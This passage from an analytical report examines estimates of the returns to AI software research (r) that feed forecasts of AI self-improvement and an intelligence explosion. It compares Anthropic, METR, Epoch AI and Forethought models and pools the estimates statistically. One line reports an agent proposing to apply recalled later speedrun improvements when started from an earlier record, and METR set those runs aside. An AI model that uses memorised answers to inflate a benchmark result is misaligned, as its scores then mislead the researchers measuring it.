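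Capability scores don't rely on people's own estimates of their productivity. Anthropic has fitted a trend to the scores of its successive models. Progress after the break in the trend is 1.86 times as fast as before if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6. The trend had been steady until Mythos Preview, so whether the pace has doubled depends on that one model, which isn't enough to show that a faster pace will last. More computing power could also have produced some of the jump.

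Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggested next step with the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20%. The trend suggests that models' research judgement is improving, but the win rates themselves are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often researchers take wrong turns.

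### How much of frontier research has a score

Anthropic argues that choosing the problem matters less than some people think. It says large ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If so, the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found concern a small part of the work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

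The history of training efficiency gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's picture. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that two large changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, contributed far more than the many small ones. But a scored search can find at least changes like the Chinchilla correction, if someone pays for large enough test runs. The calculation also leaves out post-training, where incremental work may have contributed more.

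People also disagree about which tasks count as open-ended. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents the task of supervising a strong model with a weaker one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project because the agents designed every experiment themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list it among automatically scored tasks because an automatic check graded the agents on the stronger model's performance. Anthropic also notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a kind of failure that a task's score may not reveal.

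*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models narrow and broad capabilities with separate terms, which allows for the possibility that AI systems keep getting better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other economically valuable work. A feedback loop could then speed up progress on benchmarks more than progress in general ability.

### Experiments that would measure r

These tests record how well one agent does on one task at one time, so they don't measure r, which describes how progress responds to more effort and to the progress already made. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI can improve rapidly without amplifying itself, and can enter a self-amplifying phase before any acceleration is visible. The value of r could be well below 1 despite a 52-fold speedup if that speedup uses up the available gains. It could also be above 1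 even though two papers were rejected, if the next generation of agents no longer makes the same mistakes.

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical statistics, and they propose experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each achieves. Random assignment would remove the causation problem in the chess estimate, because projects could no longer receive more resources for looking promising. It would also directly measure how strongly progress depends on compute.

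Such an experiment would have to be large. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research effort and λ is 0.39, as for Stockfish, a team with twice the computing power would progress only about 20% faster. The six speedrun records in METR's interviews took between 5 and 40 hours each and saved between 0.3% and 3.1%, so chance variation would hide a 20% difference unless very many teams took part. The laboratory would also have to stop people from shifting resources. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, 2026, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

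Varying the budget would not reveal β. Estimating β requires holding effort constant and varying the starting point, but Trammell's proposed test with groups of agents keeps the starting point fixed. The speedrun offers 82 starting points, but newer models can recall the improvements that came after them. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, one agent proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements", and METR set those runs aside.

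Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether findings from small runs hold in large ones. One speedrun finding that has carried over is Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters developed on the speedrun code in 2024. It cut the speedrun's training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. In an earlier note, METR (2026) warns that the public record includes only ideas that worked, and that training a model of 124 million parameters may look very different from training one with more than 100 billion. A fair test would take a random sample of small-scale improvements, including obscure ones, and train models of increasing size with each. If most still worked at large sizes, experiments would need little compute and the narrow fields would be better guides to AI research. Only a few companies could do the last step, which needs a frontier-size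 run.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. To test this, researchers could train the same algorithm on text prepared with methods from different years, then train algorithms from different years on the same text. If better data explained most of the gains, they would think an explosion less likely.

Agents make some of this cheaper, since a laboratory can copy the same researcher as often as it likes and start each copy with the same knowledge. Testing four starting points at three budgets, with ten repetitions of each combination, would take 120 runs and cost at most $1.2 million at METR's limit of $10,000 a run. This would estimate λ and β for one model on one small scored problem, and every new model would need its own estimates.

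## What weight takeoff models give the narrow estimates

Nobody has run the experiments needed to measure r at a frontier laboratory, so people who build takeoff models (quantitative models of how fast AI would progress once AI does the research) still estimate it from historical data. Forecasters have used narrow fields since at least 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, cited chess algorithms among his evidence that an intelligence explosion might last years or only seconds. Recent models mostly take their narrow estimates from the survey by Erdil and colleagues. The modellers disagree about which field to trust and adjust its estimate in very different ways.

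### Good data or a close match

In its 2024 post, Epoch AI gave the most weight to chess, the field with the best data, rather than to the field most like language-model research. It noted that the other four medians are above 1 and thought it very plausible that returns in software really do exceed 1. But it described none of the results as statistically significant, even though the 90% interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. It didn't combine the five values into one figure, and it concluded that they aren't strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

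Eth and Davidson ranked image recognition above the other four fields because it is more relevant to frontier AI. When they estimated how fast AI software is improving, they gave language models the most weight because automated researchers are most likely to be built on them. They had no published r for language models, but they had heard of a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

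Forethought also started from image recognition, but called it the best-quality data on the question. It is not the best by Epoch AI's standard, because it consists of one average growth rate, whereas chess has 255 measurements.

The two criteria can be combined in one calculation. Borrowing a field's r introduces error because that r may be badly measured and because its true value may differ from that of language models. On a natural-log scale, where 0.3 means a factor of 1.35 either way and 0.6 a factor of 1.8, the measurement error is about 0.18 for chess and 0.33 for image recognition. Suppose the true r of image recognition typically differs from that of language models by a factor of 1.35. Because squared errors add, chess then deserves more weight than image recognition only if its true r typically differs by a factor of less than 1.5. The published interval for image recognition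 is probably too narrow, and a more realistic measurement error of 0.48 raises this limit to 1.7. Chess would still have to be nearly as good a match as image recognition, which is hard to believe because a chess program plays only one game.

Weighting all five fields by measurement error alone gives chess 64% of the weight and an average r of 1.08. Weighting them equally gives 1.48. Someone who cares only about how close a field is to frontier language-model research would use 1.44, and someone who trusts only a proper fit would use 0.83.

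### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson added a sixth value, about 4, for algorithms in general, and ask readers to be especially sceptical of it. They divided the median improvement that Sherry and Thompson found on very large problems, 28% a year, by 7%. The 7% is roughly the yearly growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014, though most programmers don't work on better algorithms. The same division gives about 2 with the median for problems of size one million, and about 0.9 with the median for size one thousand.

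They then made two upward adjustments. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps) and techniques that make a finished model run faster. The image recognition estimate includes none of these, so they allowed a factor of up to 2. They allowed another factor of up to 2 for new abilities. Applied in full, the adjustments would raise 1.4 to 5.6, but their best guess is 1 to 4. They consider this unremarkable compared with computer hardware, since Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though that estimate may be too high.

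Accounting for fixed hardware halves r, a fairly mild cut, giving a range of 0.5 to 2. The value is expected to be near the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and near the upper end if better prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds cut would have given about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below the threshold.

It is hard to say how much the narrow fields contribute to the final range. No calculation connects the medians to the range of 1 to 4, or that range to the final one of 0.5 to 2, so a reader can't work out what would have changed if the chess value had been 1.2 instead of 0.8.

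### Forethought's chain

Forethought wrote out every step, which makes its model much easier to argue with.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
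| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments together multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones by about 0.3, so all five adjustments leave r at 86% of its starting value.

A laboratory can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a model with twice the effective compute. The doubling for capability is an estimate of how many doublings of the number of copies that better model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought puts more weight on the experiments but uses 2.

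The cut for experiments looks too small for a model that gives compute half the weight in research. If the compute available for useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the model's equations would give a cut of half. A cut of a quarter is right if that compute grew about a third as fast. Forethought defends the cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the best models, and that laboratories can't run more of those than they used to.

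The factor of 9/16 also comes from image recognition. It is the ratio of two doubling times for training efficiency, nine months and 16 months. Forethought attributes the whole gap to algorithms that only became useful as hardware grew, but some of it probably comes from differences in how the two figures were measured.

Forethought draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. Nearly 60% of the draws are above 1. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.63, barely more than the 0.60 that the spread of the five narrow medians implies for a new field. The range would therefore be about right if the only uncertainty were which field language models resemble. It leaves almost no room for uncertainty about the five adjustments, although Forethought calls its assumptions for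 converting better capabilities into extra copies speculative.

The starting field matters a good deal. The table below applies the same proportional changes to each field's median and keeps the factor of three on either side.

| Starting field | Median r | r after the chain | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.9 | 46% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.2 | 58% |
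| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.4 | 64% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 3.0 | about 100% |

The doubling for capability doesn't suit chess, because it converts training efficiency, which chess data don't measure. Without the doubling, the chess value would end near 0.35.

In an appendix, Forethought estimates r without counting new abilities. By the Chinchilla rules, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of equal quality by only two to four times, which lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. Forethought then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that reduce the compute finished models use, such as distillation, sending easy tasks to smaller models and storing numbers at lower precision. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But the appendix leaves out the three downward steps of the main chain. Including them lowers the range to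 0.3 to 0.6, and the case for acceleration then depends entirely on the value of new abilities.

The value of r affects some parts of the headline forecast more than others. In one variant, Forethought has AI speed up research gradually before taking over completely, raises the median r to 1.7, and moves the efficiency ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year hardly changes, from 56% to 59%, while the chance of at least ten years rises from 17% to 32%. The chance of three years' progress in one depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which isn't estimated from the narrow fields.

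Giving r less weight also does not necessarily make a forecast more cautious. AI 2027's forecast relied less on returns to research and more on estimates of how long people would need to build superhuman AI without AI help. Forethought roughly calculates that its own model gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

### One default for a whole economy

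Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks and the extra output pays for more chips and research. For software, Epoch AI uses an r "on the order of 1.25" and attributes it to a range of fields, including image recognition and chess. It doesn't explain how it reached the number. The plain average of the five medians is 1.7, or 1.23 without SAT, so perhaps Epoch AI discounted SAT.

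Epoch AI then borrows λ = 0.4 from Stockfish and sets β to 0.4/1.25, or 0.32, so that λ/β equals the r of 1.25 taken from a group of fields. It allows β to vary from 0.1 to 1, which at this λ gives an r from 4 down to 0.4, close to Forethought's range.

GATE's simulation uses a value much lower than 1.25 because it measures research effort in spending. Epoch AI assumes that 1% more money buys 0.35% more research labour, which reduces λ to 0.14 and the return per dollar to about 0.44. (One of its tables lists a default λ of 0.0625, but its calculation of the research productivity constant uses 0.14.) The threshold of 1 doesn't apply to the 0.44 figure, because people in the model pay for research out of the economy's output and AI contributes by making the economy larger.

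Image recognition also influences GATE's efficiency ceiling, a 100,000-fold improvement on 2025 software. In one argument for the ceiling, Epoch AI estimates that the least computation that could train a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, is about ten orders of magnitude below what a leading classifier used. In another, it notes that language and image models have gained about four orders of magnitude in efficiency since 2014 and supposes that another four are more likely than not. Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50-fold to 100 million-fold.

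### What the 2026 papers assume

Chan and colleagues use r as their main evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they warn that the data are limited. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers in language modelling, image recognition and reinforcement learning, so two of the three values come from narrow fields. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill's newsletter also contains the estimate of 0.96, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. At that value, the pace would slowly fall after full automation.

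The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Eth and Davidson. Davidson also worked on the Forethought model, and Ho is an author of both the newsletter and the survey behind the narrow values. These forecasts agree mostly because they share inputs.

In other recent work, the outcome depends less on the software value. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

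A low return for software needn't rule out an explosion if AI also improves chips. Suppose AI did all the research on both, and better chips replaced the old ones at once. The number of AI researchers would rise with the product of the two efficiencies, and progress would accelerate if the two returns added up to more than 1. With chess's 0.83 for software, the return for chips would only have to exceed 0.17, and historical estimates for hardware are 5 to 7. Real chips take years to design, make and install, so this result has little bearing on the first year after automation, the period that software-only models cover.

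In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, acceleration sustains itself only if the product of r and two other factors exceeds 1. If r were a fifth higher, each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 12.5% instead of 15% to meet that condition. Better evidence on r would not settle how much greater capability speeds up algorithmic progress. METR's note on the paper, by two of its economists, identifies that relationship as the most uncertain. The two also list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including data shortages, compute shortages, and skills that help only with AI research, but find none of the evidence for them overwhelming.

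Ord's argument doesn't depend on a measured r. He asks how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, and proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if those times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the tenth trip takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth a hundredth, the sum has no limit, and capability stays finite at every date even if each trip multiplies it enormously. If the times shrink slightly faster, capability can become infinite even though each trip adds less than the one before. Even with an r of 3.5, the sum would have to be finite for capability to become infinite at a finite date, although growth would still be very fast.

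Forethought tested something similar by assuming that training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed, with the chance of ten years of progress in one year going from 17% to 19%. Ord doubts that the cycle can keep shortening indefinitely, but this is compatible with Forethought's forecasts, which cover a limited stretch of progress.

### Pooling the five fields

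The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations and don't come from any of these models. They treat the five narrow medians as random draws from a single population of software fields that includes language modelling.

The geometric mean of the five fields' median estimates of r is 1.48. Given their spread and the uncertainty in the mean, the natural logarithm of r in a new field would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The new field's r would have a two-in-three chance of falling between about 0.8 and 2.7, and about a 74% chance of exceeding 1. Excluding SAT lowers the mean to 1.19. Applying Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds cut for fixed compute to the five-field mean lowers it to about 0.5, and the chance that r exceeds 1 to about 12%.

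A forecaster also has the direct estimate from OpenAI's inputs, 0.96. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so that an estimate with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight:

ln r = (w₁ ln r₁ + w₂ ln r₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1/σ²

The narrow value is r₁ = 1.48, with σ₁ = 0.6. The direct value is r₂ = 0.96, with σ₂ assumed to be 0.5, which means a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. The weights are 2.8 and 4, so the narrow fields get 41% of the total weight, and the combined r is about 1.15.

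But a σ₁ of 0.6 covers only the differences among the five fields. Language modelling differs from all of them, so a forecaster might double σ₁ to 1.2. The table shows the result, and what happens if the direct estimate is 2.0, the value that follows from Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain a year.

| Treatment of the narrow value | Its weight | Combined r if the direct estimate is 0.96 | Combined r if it is 2.0 |
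|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ = 0.6 | 41% | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| σ₁ = 1.2 | 15% | 1.02 | 1.91 |
| Ignored | 0% | 0.96 | 2.0 |

The value of r depends much more on how fast language models are gaining efficiency than on how much weight the chess and SAT solver estimates get. Moving across a row changes r by more than half, while moving down a column changes it by at most a fifth.

### Widening the range or moving the estimate

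Doubling σ₁ lowers the combined r if the direct estimate is 0.96 and raises it if the direct estimate is 2.0. A wider range represents doubt about the narrow value without implying that it is too high or too low, so the combined estimate moves towards the other evidence. If an error has a known direction, the estimate itself needs correcting. If the same error affects the direct estimate, that estimate needs the same correction, because no choice of weights can remove an error that both share.

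| Difference or flaw | Effect on r | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments is fixed | Lower, by a quarter to two thirds | Lower both the narrow and the direct values |
| Some algorithms pay off only on larger hardware | Lower | Lower both |
| Some fields measure training efficiency, not running costs | Lower, by up to half | Lower those fields only |
| Fields with a clear score may improve unusually fast | Probably lower | Lower the narrow values slightly and widen their range |
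| Language models gain new abilities | Disputed | Widen |
| Author counts mismeasure research effort | Either way | Widen |
| Software approaches its ceiling | Lower over time | Let r fall during the simulation |
| Research effort jumps a thousandfold | Little evidence of a change in r | Treat through λ, which sets the speed |

Parts of the table are matters of judgement. For example, Eth and Davidson would raise r for new abilities, while Tadepalli would leave the running-cost condition unchanged and add a separate condition for the tasks that AI can do. As long as informed people disagree about the sign, it seems more honest to use a wider range.

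For fixed compute, by contrast, almost everyone agrees on the direction of the adjustment, so a forecaster who only widened the range would predictably overestimate r. A cut of a quarter, like Forethought's, lowers the combined estimate from 1.15 to 0.86, and a cut of two thirds lowers it to 0.38. If the direct estimate is 2.0, the same cuts give 1.33 and 0.59, so in that case whether progress accelerates depends on the size of the cut. That size is also uncertain, so a careful model would draw it from a range for each run, as Forethought does for r as a whole.

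### How much weight is reasonable

The best argument for giving the narrow estimates substantial weight is that the direct data on frontier language-model research are poor, so even a loosely relevant comparison is useful. The 0.96 estimate relies on data from one company over about three years, an efficiency rate that Ho would now put several times higher, and a compute share that nobody has measured.

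The narrow estimates also agree more closely than their reputation suggests. Board games, logic puzzles, scheduling problems and photographs have little in common, yet the central estimates of r all lie between 0.83 and 3.54, a factor of about four. Across the economy and computer hardware, r ranges from about 0.25 to 7, a factor of 28. Knowing that a field is software therefore narrows the range considerably and makes values of 0.1 or 10 look unlikely for language models. The laboratory calculation alone can't show this, because Whitfill's correction for selection bias would lower its result to about 0.1.

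One reason to give the narrow estimates little weight is that researchers chose the fields for their clear scores and public records. Software had also improved a lot in most of these fields, whereas about half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families had not improved much. The average return across the five fields is therefore probably not the average across software fields in general. There is also no list of software fields from which language modelling could be treated as a random draw.

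Averaging also reduces only the errors that differ between fields, such as one author count that is too high and another that is too low. Four of the five values, however, amount to dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut that overestimated r for Stockfish by a factor of 2.9. If those four fields were all as far from steady growth as Stockfish was, correcting for this would lower the geometric mean from 1.48 to about 0.63. Adding ten more fields measured the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither does the standard deviation of 0.6, which measures only how much the five values differ from one another.

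The direct estimate uses the same shortcut and comes from the same period of growing hardware, so its errors are probably correlated with those of the narrow values. Inverse-variance weighting assumes uncorrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original spreads of 0.6 and 0.5, the best combined estimate is 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the direct estimate alone. On these assumptions, adding the narrow estimates, which draw on five fields and decades of data, reduces the uncertainty about language models by about 7%.
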